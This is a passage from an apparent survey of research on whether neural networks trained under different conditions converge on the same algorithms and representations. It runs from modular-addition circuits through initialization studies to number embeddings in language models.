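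Two measurements help distinguish the algorithms. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, as it should in Pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with normal attention. Gradient symmetricity is high if the scores respond in the same way to small changes in either input's point, as they should if the network begins by adding the points. It was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with normal attention. Within single circles of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

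Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to normal. Among networks with clear circles, most used Pizza at the fixed end and Clock at the normal end, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch came closer to normal attention. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than the attention. Near the switching point, a small change in width or attention could change the algorithm, though the data and the final accuracy stayed the same. The random starting weights also affected which algorithm a network learned. At a width of 1,024 with fully normal attention, they found a Pizza network after several tries.

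The evidence for an effect of architecture is much stronger than the evidence for an effect of seed, because the main experiments varied attention and width. The comparison also excluded most of the networks, since only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones met the criterion for circles. In the rest, plots of the number positions showed lines or looping curves, which the paper does not explain.

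In these experiments, the training data narrowed the possible algorithms a great deal, since both algorithms use circles, but the architecture determined how the network used them. This is a problem for the view that data alone determines which algorithm a network learns.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks trained to combine permutations, which are shuffles of a list. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle with the same effect as performing both. Shuffles, like the numbers in modular addition, form a group, meaning that any two can be combined and each can be undone.

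Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks by composition through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and the method becomes the Clock. Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations and reported circuits based on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say that the two studies used identical training conditions and that Stander and colleagues' result refutes the general claim of Chughtai and colleagues. Their own theory builds on cosets, so they are also a party to the dispute.

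The set of all shuffles that send card 1 to place 3 is a coset. If the first shuffle sends card 1 to place 2, and the second sends the card in place 2 to place 3, the combined shuffle belongs to this set. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined shuffle.

In this example the two proposals are more similar than they sound. We can write a shuffle as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one in row 3, column 1 if card 1 goes to place 3. This grid is a representation, and each entry shows whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Finding these entries inside a network therefore doesn't show whether the network multiplies matrices or uses the coset information in another way. To tell which it does, we need evidence from the steps that combine the two inputs.

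### An approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock, Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm. They liken this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo a large $n$ into several modulo smaller numbers. For example, if $n=91=7\times13$ and the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, and the answer is the number where the two cosets intersect.

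A unit with a wave-like response can carry this kind of information. With $n=66$ and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the unit responds identically to all multiples of 6. With $n=67$, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly in this way. But at frequency 11, the wave completes 66/67 of a full turn between 0 and 6, so the unit responds almost identically to both. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. In their algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies, chosen more or less at random during training. Units at each frequency find approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up the evidence. On this account, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one part of the algorithm.

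The theory also estimates how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose each of $m$ randomly chosen frequencies $k_1,\dots,k_m$ contributes equally to the score of candidate $c$:

$$h(c)=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi k_l(c-a-b)}{n}.$$

The correct answer scores $m$. McCracken and colleagues show by an approximate argument that, with probability at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ if

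$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=59$, a success probability $\rho=0.95$ and a margin $\delta=0.1$, the numerator is $8.16+4.61=12.76$ and the denominator is $3.45-1=2.45$. The condition therefore requires more than 5.2 frequencies, so at least six. For an $n$ a hundred times larger, it requires only nine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is slightly stricter than it has to be. Five frequencies already reduce the chance of failure to about 1.6 per cent under the volume formula from an earlier step of the proof.

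Earlier studies found between three and seven frequencies in networks that learn their own positions for the numbers. This matches the required number, but the match is weak evidence because $\rho$ and $\delta$ can be chosen freely. Choosing $\rho=0.5$ and $\delta=0.156$, for example, lowers the requirement to 4.1. The stronger prediction is that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with $n$ up to 4,013 and ordinary networks with $n$ up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts well.

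They also offer an explanation of the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded. Those plots used principal components, the directions in which the number positions vary most. If one axis comes from a circle with one frequency and the other axis from a circle with another, the plot shows a looping curve even though the network contains two ordinary circles. If this is right, many of the excluded networks were more ordinary than they looked in the plots.

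### A margin that predicts the features

Theory predicts which frequencies appear in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. McCracken and colleagues report that, for these networks, Morwani and colleagues proved that an earlier construction by Gromov maximises the margin, which gradient descent tends to increase. In this solution each unit responds at a single frequency, and all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies appear.

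A case with $n=5$ shows why using every frequency helps. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score $\cos 72^\circ=0.31$, so the correct answer leads by 0.69. If we add frequency 2, the correct answer scores 2 and every wrong answer scores $0.31-0.81=-0.5$. The correct answer now leads every wrong answer by 2.5, or 1.25 per frequency.

Trained networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn all the frequencies, as predicted. This supports the optimiser account, because a known bias of gradient descent predicts specific internal features as well as good accuracy. The prediction also depends on the data, since the symmetry of addition makes waves the best features for maximising the margin.

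This success is limited in two ways. Experiments on modular addition usually include weight decay, so explicit regularisation may partly explain the preference for large margins relative to weight size. Networks also use far fewer frequencies if they learn their own embeddings for the numbers or have more than one hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues show that this smaller set can still give a useful margin, but the largest possible margin in their model requires every frequency, and they say they do not know why the number drops.

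### Discs and doughnuts

The claim that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm became stronger in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the units that share a frequency as a single group. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the two inputs. Before the ReLU, a typical first-layer unit computes

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_1)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_2),$$

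where the phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ set the positions at which the unit responds most. If the two phases are equal, this expands to

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi_1-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi_1.$$

Each unit in the group then depends only on the sum of the two inputs' points, as in Pizza, and the group's activity over all input pairs fills a flat disc. If the phases vary independently, the group preserves both points separately, and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the angle sum that defines Clock.

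Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Pizza and Clock, and found the disc in both. They then trained hundreds of networks and found the disc again in both attention variants and in a simple network that adds the two inputs' positions. A network that receives the two positions side by side formed the torus instead. The researchers conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

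Their own results don't fully support that conclusion. In the network with normal attention, some first-layer units carry an additional wave that depends on $a+b$, which is what multiplying the inputs would produce. The two attention variants have similar distributions of units' preferred inputs, about 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance between distributions, while each is about 0.2 from the side-by-side network. But the difference between the variants is statistically significant, and the distance rises to 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that this metric misclassifies some networks, but the average difference is still large. The two variants share much of their first-layer geometry, and the one with normal attention probably does some extra computation.

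### Why a circle at all

For ordinary classification, a theory called neural collapse predicts that late in training the network places the classes as far from each other as possible, at the corners of a shape called a simplex. For $n=97$ classes, the simplex needs 96 dimensions, while a circle needs two.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain the circle as a compromise between separation and cost. They compare the two arrangements of the output weights using the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. In their example the simplex has the lower loss by 0.236, but its nuclear norm is 96.5 and the circle's is 13.9. The circle therefore wins if the penalty coefficient is above

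$$\frac{0.236}{96.50-13.93}\approx0.0029.$$

They also argue that the output weights form the circle first. The training signal then pulls the number positions into the same plane, and weight decay removes whatever lies outside it.

The network in this example has barely learned the task. At the scale of hidden activity that Tan and colleagues assume, the simplex gives the correct answer a probability of 2.8 per cent and the circle 2.2 per cent. With hidden activity ten times larger, their formulas give 99.6 per cent for the simplex and 8 per cent for the circle, and the threshold rises about tenfold. A single circle is a poor classifier for 97 answers because neighbouring candidates are so close together. The correct answer scores only 0.002 more than the next, out of a maximum of 1.

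Real networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies, which the analysis leaves out. Six circles would occupy 12 dimensions, far fewer than 96, so the general idea of a trade-off could still hold. If it does, the preference for few dimensions comes largely from the cyclic structure of the task and from weight decay, which practitioners can change.

### Could the unifying description have been false?

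McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the actual Chinese Remainder Theorem when $n$ has several factors. Early results seemed to support this, but networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor of $n$, alongside others that matched none. The researchers then broadened their hypothesis from cosets to approximate cosets. Revising a theory after a failed prediction is reasonable, but the new version must still rule out some possible results.

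The definition of an approximate coset rules out very little by itself. For $n=67$, a unit at frequency 11 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and the definition allows even larger sets. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-like unit satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Some units that are not wave-like also respond on sets that fit the definition. For example, a network could add $a$ and $b$ on an ordinary number line and subtract $n$ if the total is too large, without using circles or remainders from smaller numbers. Its units would switch on above some threshold, so for a fixed $b$ each would respond to a run of consecutive numbers, which counts as an approximate coset.

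The claim about waves is much easier to refute. McCracken and colleagues tested it by replacing the responses of real units with fitted waves and checking whether the network still answered every question correctly. The school-arithmetic network would have failed this test, because a single wave can capture only about 61 per cent of the variance in a straight ramp. In ordinary networks, the replacement worked in every layer across a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. In transformers, simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in $a+b$. The prediction of logarithmic growth can also be refuted, and it fails for networks with one hidden layer and separate inputs, which the theory has to treat as an exception.

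The account of discs and tori also mixes strong and weak claims. The finding that first-layer activity is disc-shaped is strong because it could have turned out otherwise. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle. This claim is weaker, because any network that puts its inputs and outputs on circles must compute that map to solve the task. A pair of points, one on each of two input circles, is a point on a torus, and modular addition sends it to a point on a circle.

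In cognitive science, David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and the physical means of carrying it out. McCracken and colleagues place their unifying description at the first level. Networks that solve the same problem agree at that level almost automatically, so their agreement is weak evidence of convergence. At more detailed levels, most of the networks use waves, but the frequencies vary from run to run. If two networks with $n=59$ each chose six of the 29 possible frequencies at random, they would share only 1.2 on average. The choice of frequency also changes which numbers are neighbours. On a circle with frequency 1, the number 0 lies next to 1 and 58. With frequency 17, one of the frequencies in the published Pizza network, it lies next to 7 and 52. A direct comparison of nearest neighbours could therefore make two networks look unrelated when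 they differ only in how they order the numbers around the circle.

We can test a level of description by checking whether it predicts something that a coarser one misses. The distinction between Clock and Pizza passes this test, at least for single circles, because it predicts which inputs will fail. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their networks to one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

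## Repeated training with a different seed, starting scale or optimiser

Most networks trained on modular addition use sine waves to compute their answers, but the frequencies differ from run to run. Nobody can yet read the whole algorithm of a practical image classifier or language model from its weights, so researchers repeat the training with one thing changed, such as the seed, the scale of the starting weights or the optimiser, and compare the finished models.

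These comparisons measure path dependence, the sensitivity of a model's final behaviour to details of the training process. If path dependence is low, we can predict the outcome from the data and the training method's general biases, without following each step of training. If it is high, the order in which a network learns features affects the outcome, because learning one feature early can remove the error that would have led the network to learn another. A check halfway through training is then a better guide to the finished model, but two laboratories with slightly different methods may get different results.

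### What agreement between seeds leaves open

The simplest test is to change only the seed. If all but one in a quadrillion random starts led to the same solution, nobody would find the exception by trying new seeds. Yet picking it out takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$, and a researcher can easily change a network by more than that. Training with an extra penalty for the first hundred steps and then removing it might be enough to reach the exception.

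The same thing happens in the two-weight linear model. If every seed starts close to (0, 0), the final fit barely varies between seeds, but a run started at (3, 0) converges to a different fit.

Whether to call this path dependence is partly a question of definition, since the path makes no difference among the runs that the recipe actually produces. But the difference between sensitivity to the seed and sensitivity to the recipe matters in practice, because agreement between seeds is evidence of what will happen if we run the same recipe again, and only very weak evidence of what will happen under a different one.

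### Changing the scale of the starting weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales $\sigma_w$ for the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5. They combined each scale with five optimisers and five batch sizes, and ran every combination with ten seeds. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell gradually over 300 epochs. From each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

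With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images at every starting scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. The gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 points under Adam, 4.7 under AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 under Muon, a newer optimiser that also reshapes the gradient before each step.

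SGD was much less reproducible than Adam when the starting scale changed, but more reproducible when only the seed changed. At the smallest scale, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across the ten SGD runs and 2.3 points across the ten Adam runs.

Das and colleagues deliberately used a lower learning rate than practitioners usually use with SGD. They then varied the procedure to see what would reduce the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

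| Procedure | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | 21.9 | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Longer training barely narrowed the gap. Higher learning rates narrowed it more, especially with small batches, and a penalty on large weights removed nearly all of it. Some of these figures come from a single seed. The networks trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 16 also fitted only about 91 per cent of the training images, so the 4.5 in that row is not fully comparable with the other figures.

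Das and colleagues tested a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly shifted and flipped images) only at the smallest and largest starting scales. With batches of 128, it reached 94.2 per cent at both. With batches of 16, it was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch.

With large starting weights, ResNet-9 still fitted the training images but did badly on new ones, while networks of 56 and 110 layers could no longer fit even the training images. For SGD with batches of 128, the gap was slightly smaller in the deeper networks than in ResNet-9, at 24.2 points with 56 layers and 20.4 with 110.

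### How fast the starting point stops mattering

To explain the pattern, Das and colleagues use the network whose output is the product of two weights, $ac$. Gradient flow preserves the starting imbalance $D = a^2 - c^2$, but real training takes finite steps. If $g$ is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product $ac$, one step changes the weights to

$$a' = a - \eta g c, \qquad c' = c - \eta g a,$$

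and the new imbalance is

$$D' = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,D.$$

Each step therefore shrinks the imbalance slightly, by an amount that depends on the square of the learning rate. Without noise, $g$ falls to zero once the network fits the data, and the shrinking stops. With noisy batches of $B$ examples, $g^2$ stays at roughly $1/B$ on average, if we set the noise in a single example to 1. Weight decay with strength $\lambda$ multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, which shrinks the imbalance by a further fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$, whether or not the network fits the data.

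Suppose the batch is a single example and $\lambda$ is 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.01, noise alone halves the imbalance in about 6,900 steps, and weight decay alone does so in about 3,500. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 makes noise take a hundred times as many steps (about 690,000), but weight decay only ten times as many (about 35,000).

Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter, which breaks the exact cancellation that conserves the imbalance. The imbalance can then change in proportion to $\eta$ itself. Das and colleagues claim only that Adam can change the imbalance much faster, not that it always shrinks it.

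Adding up these effects over training gives three "clocks" for forgetting the start:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac1B\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda\sum_k\eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k\eta_k.$$

They explain why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD clock is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000, ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate. Across the SGD runs without a weight penalty, the gap is generally smaller when the clock value is higher. Five of the eight settings have clock values below 1, and all five have gaps of at least 21.9 points. The gap is 9.7 points at a clock value of 4.7, 8.1 at 7.3, and 4.5 at 469.

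Settings with the same reading on the weight-decay clock can also have similar gaps. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 both give a reading of 0.94, and their gaps are 18.5 and 17.4 points. The match is weaker elsewhere. One setting has a reading of 4.7 and a gap of 0.9 points, while another has a reading of 7.5 and a gap of 2.8. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way of organising the results and prove the clocks' scaling only for linear networks.

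### Does the initial bias survive?

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation accumulated during training, not from the preference already present in random networks. This would be a serious problem for the volume account, but their experiment doesn't quite test that account.

Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed into this step by 25 leaves the output essentially unchanged, so in those layers a larger starting scale hardly alters which functions random networks compute. It does slow training, however. The gradient becomes 25 times smaller while the weights become 25 times larger, so the proportional change in the weights at each SGD step is 625 times smaller. This is in effect a far lower learning rate, which by the argument above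 makes training more like gradient flow. With Adam, which largely ignores the size of the gradient, the proportional change is only about 25 times smaller. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so restores the speed.

If this is the main cause, the 26-point gap is strong evidence for the optimiser account, in which the optimiser's dynamics affect which solution a network reaches. It is much weaker evidence about the initial bias, which was nearly the same in all the networks. The tuned recipe removes the effect of the starting scale, but the architecture's bias towards simple functions could still have contributed to the 94.2 per cent. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias itself in networks of tanh units, but this also affected training.

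Nor does the equal accuracy at the two extreme scales establish equal solutions. For that, we have to compare predictions image by image.

### Training paths in the space of predictions

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, covering six architectures, three optimisers, and various batch sizes, learning rates, penalties and seeds. Mao and colleagues saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes on all 50,000 training images. This places every model in the same 450,000-dimensional space, whatever its architecture.

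They measured the distance between two models $p$ and $q$ as

$$d(p,q) = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)},$$

where $p_n(c)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class $c$ for image $n$. Identical predictions have distance 0. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is at distance 1.15 from the correct labels. Since some networks train faster than others, Mao and colleagues compared two training runs at points where they had made equal progress from that uninformed state towards the correct labels.

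Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between models, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent. At equal progress, networks trained with different recipes were typically 0.1 to 0.15 apart, a small distance compared with the 1.15 they had to cover. Changing the seed made very little difference. Architecture separated the paths most, followed by optimiser and batch size, while weight decay hardly mattered. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved along it faster.

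The paths are alike partly because they share both ends. All ordinary networks begin close to equal probabilities, and all successful ones end close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues therefore also started some networks elsewhere, by training a convolutional network on random labels before switching it to the true ones. These networks moved back towards equal probabilities and joined the usual path, most of them within about three epochs, even though the direct route to the true labels stays far from equal probabilities.

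This is good evidence of convergence in behaviour from very different starts, although the test used a single architecture and optimiser. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same easy images early and the same hard ones late. They also trained networks on artificial data. When a few directions in the data varied far more than the rest, as is common in real datasets, training paths from distant starts merged quickly. The paths were still low-dimensional when all directions varied equally or when the labels were random, so learnable patterns in the labels cannot be the full explanation. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the inputs and to the shared starting region, so their explanation involves both the data and the training recipe.

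The architectures differed more clearly on test images. The median test error was 9.6 per cent for large residual networks and 39.7 per cent for fully connected ones, although both had median training errors of 1.5 per cent or less. Networks of the same architecture tended to get the same images wrong. Architecture therefore affects predictions where the training data don't determine the answer, and all the runs in an ordinary seed study share the same architecture.

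The finding is compatible with the large gap that Das and colleagues measured, because their SGD networks also agreed on nearly all the training labels but differed on new images. In addition, Mao and colleagues did not vary the starting scale systematically.

### When every example is new

Both studies trained networks on the same images many times. Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once, and SGD's noise seems to play a different role in that case. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations using image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model they trained on web text. When they repeated a limited dataset, small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data than large ones, as earlier work had found. When nearly every batch contained fresh data, large batches did better after any given number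 of steps, and the only advantage of small batches was that each step took less computation.

Small and large batches might lead to different solutions, with large batches finding the better one. Or they might follow the same course, which Vyas and colleagues call the golden path, with noise from small batches merely scattering the network around it. To test this, they trained one network with small batches and another with large ones, then switched the first to large batches partway through. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as the other network's, in some cases shifted in time. If the small batches had led to a separate, worse solution, reducing the noise should not have lowered the loss so quickly.

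They prove a simple case in which the noise has no lasting effect. If the loss is $w^\top Hw$ for a fixed matrix $H$, an SGD step with noise $\xi_t$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = (I - 2\eta H)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

The noise averages to zero and the gradient is proportional to the weights, so the average path of SGD is exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. In the network with output $ac$, by contrast, the noise in one weight's step is multiplied by the other weight, and the imbalance between the two weights drifts.

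This need not conflict with the theorem of Ziyin and Chuang, in which SGD's noise makes representations match. Shrinking the imbalance changes $a$ and $c$ but not the function $ac$. Vyas and colleagues make their claim about the loss and the network's predictions, and say that a simple version of it fails for the weights. Noise could therefore affect which internal representation of a function the network learns without changing the function.

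Matching loss curves are only modest evidence that two models have learned the same function, since many different models can have the same average loss. Vyas and colleagues also report that models trained with different amounts of noise make similar predictions on individual examples. These examples were of the kind the models had trained on, where we should most expect agreement.

### Runs that differ only on unfamiliar sentences

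McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, showed that models with similar scores on an ordinary test can still generalise very differently. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

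The team then used sentences designed to expose reliance on shared words. "The judge thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other, so a model that uses this shortcut will get the pair wrong. Accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the runs.

The fine-tuning examples presumably did little to separate a rule based on shared words from one based on sentence structure, since both work on most of them. Small random differences in training were enough to change how much each model relied on the shared-word shortcut. The data account can explain the narrow range on ordinary sentences, because the data constrain those answers. It makes no definite prediction about the swapped pairs, on which the models disagreed despite sharing nearly all of their training setup.

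Pretraining a language model many times takes a lot of compute, so comparable studies are recent and use small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but a few runs were clear outliers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never fully did. The models also agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". An average over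 all text could therefore hide disagreement about rare words, much as ordinary test sentences did with the differences between McCoy's models.

Das and colleagues cite these seed studies as a reason to measure the effect of the starting weights in language models too. They also cite *SeedPrints* (2026), which reports that traces of the starting weights can identify the seed a large language model started from. Such a trace need not affect anything a user would notice, but it shows that training did not fully erase the influence of the starting weights.

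### Recurrent networks and the solutions they miss

Neuroscientists have a practical interest in whether training runs reach the same solution. They train recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other over time, on tasks from animal experiments. They treat each trained network as a hypothesis about how a brain might do the task, so if every run reaches the same solution, they get only one hypothesis.

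In a well-studied task, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that says which one to add up. The network must output the running total of the selected stream and ignore the other. A single unit shows how feedback can store a total. If its activity $x$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wx + u(t),$$

then setting $w = 1$ leaves $dx/dt = u(t)$, so $x$ adds up the input and stays where it is when the input stops. With $w = 0.9$ the stored total leaks away. The values at which $x$ can rest without input form a line of fixed points. Networks trained on the full task typically form two such lines, one for each stream.

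In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks of several architectures on tasks of this kind. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points, and how the activity moved between them, was often the same. Scores based on geometry alone could therefore make two networks look different when they used the same mechanism.

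Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether other mechanisms exist that ordinary training misses. They trained 40 networks on the two-stream task, using ten seeds at each of four starting scales. All 40 formed the two lines of fixed points, and a linear map could predict the activity of any one of them almost perfectly from that of any other. They then trained a further network with the loss

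$$L' = L + \lambda\,S(R_{\text{new}}, R_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $L$ is the error on the task, and $S$ measures how well the new network's activity $R_{\text{new}}$ linearly predicts that of a standard network, $R_{\text{ref}}$. A third network can carry a penalty for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

Qian and Pehlevan exclude the activity that produces the output from the comparison, because any two networks that do the task correctly must share it. They penalise predicting the old network's activity from the new network's, so any copy of the old solution raises the penalty. If they had penalised prediction in the other direction, the new network could have kept a copy and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

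The alternative networks solved the task differently. Their activity oscillated, and they did not store the total along a line of fixed points. A linear readout could recover the values of both streams from the standard networks' activity, but it recovered the ignored stream much less reliably from the first alternative network. On a second task, in which the network must remember three on-or-off signals, the alternatives kept the memories without resting at stable points. Some alternatives did better than standard networks under harder or unfamiliar conditions.

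The task therefore left at least two kinds of solution open, and all 40 ordinary runs reached the same one. This counts against the simplest form of the data account, since the task did not rule out the alternatives. We can't tell from the experiment whether the optimiser steers training away from them or whether they occupy too little of weight space for an ordinary run to find. Qian and Pehlevan also cite work by Pagan and colleagues on a similar decision task, in which a large population of trained networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

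### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Other tasks do give different solutions from run to run. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a reason to expect less variety on harder tasks, which is that there are fewer ways to solve them. They call this the contravariance principle. If a harder task includes an easier one, any network that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, but not the reverse. For example, a network that remembers three on-or-off signals has to keep eight combinations apart, while one that remembers a single signal needs only two states. The principle is a version of the data account that also predicts when convergence should be strong.

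In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including a memory task, and made the tasks harder in steps, for instance by adding signals to remember. They measured how much networks with the same training differed in behaviour, in the dynamics of their activity and in their weights.

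Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike, as the principle predicts, but made their weights less alike and had mixed effects on behaviour. The weights differed more plausibly because a harder task moves them further from their random starting values, so different runs can end up further apart. Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour. This is harder to explain by the task alone, because a larger network has more ways of solving the same task.

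These measurements support the principle only for the solutions that training finds, but the principle concerns all the solutions that exist. These two sets can differ greatly. In Qian and Pehlevan's experiment, comparing the 40 ordinary networks alone would have suggested that the task had only one solution.

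## Language models trained on altered text

Removing one regularity from the training text tests the data account more directly than changing the seed, the starting scale or the optimiser. The rest of the training setup stays fixed, and researchers check whether a feature that models usually share disappears. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the way language models represent whole numbers.

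### Periods and remainders

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. Nothing in the model's design indicates that 417 follows 416. After training, we can put the embeddings $x_0,\dots,x_{999}$ in numerical order and look for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform,

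$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n},\qquad N=1000.$$

If part of the pattern repeats every $T$ numbers, the size of $F_\nu$ usually spikes at $\nu=1/T$. For $T=2$, the exponential alternates between 1 and −1, so the transform subtracts the odd numbers' embeddings from the even numbers'.

A linear probe is a stricter test. It is a simple classifier that tries to read off the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, using only flat boundaries between groups of embeddings. Fu and colleagues trained each probe on nine tenths of the numbers, tested it on the rest, and reported Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

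$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

The κ scores are percentages, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At period 10, a κ of 85 means the probe gets 86.5 per cent of the remainders right.

A spike does not guarantee a readable remainder. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction that we can shrink to eight numbers and one-dimensional embeddings. Let $x_n$ be the remainder of $n$ after division by 2, plus $B$ times the number of complete pairs below $n$:

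| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B=0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| $B=10$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

In both rows the odd embeddings add up to 4 more than the even ones, so the period-2 component is the same. In the first row, a single cut at 0.6 separates odd from even. In the second, odd and even alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies only five of the eight correctly.

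The theorem also goes slightly too far in stating that no linear probe can beat chance when there is no Fourier power at period $T$ or its harmonics. The proof shows only that the groups then have equal averages, and skewed groups can still be partly separable. For example, if one group is −1, −1, 2 and the other is 1, 1, −2, both average zero, but a cut at zero sorts four of the six values correctly.

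### Shared spikes without shared structure

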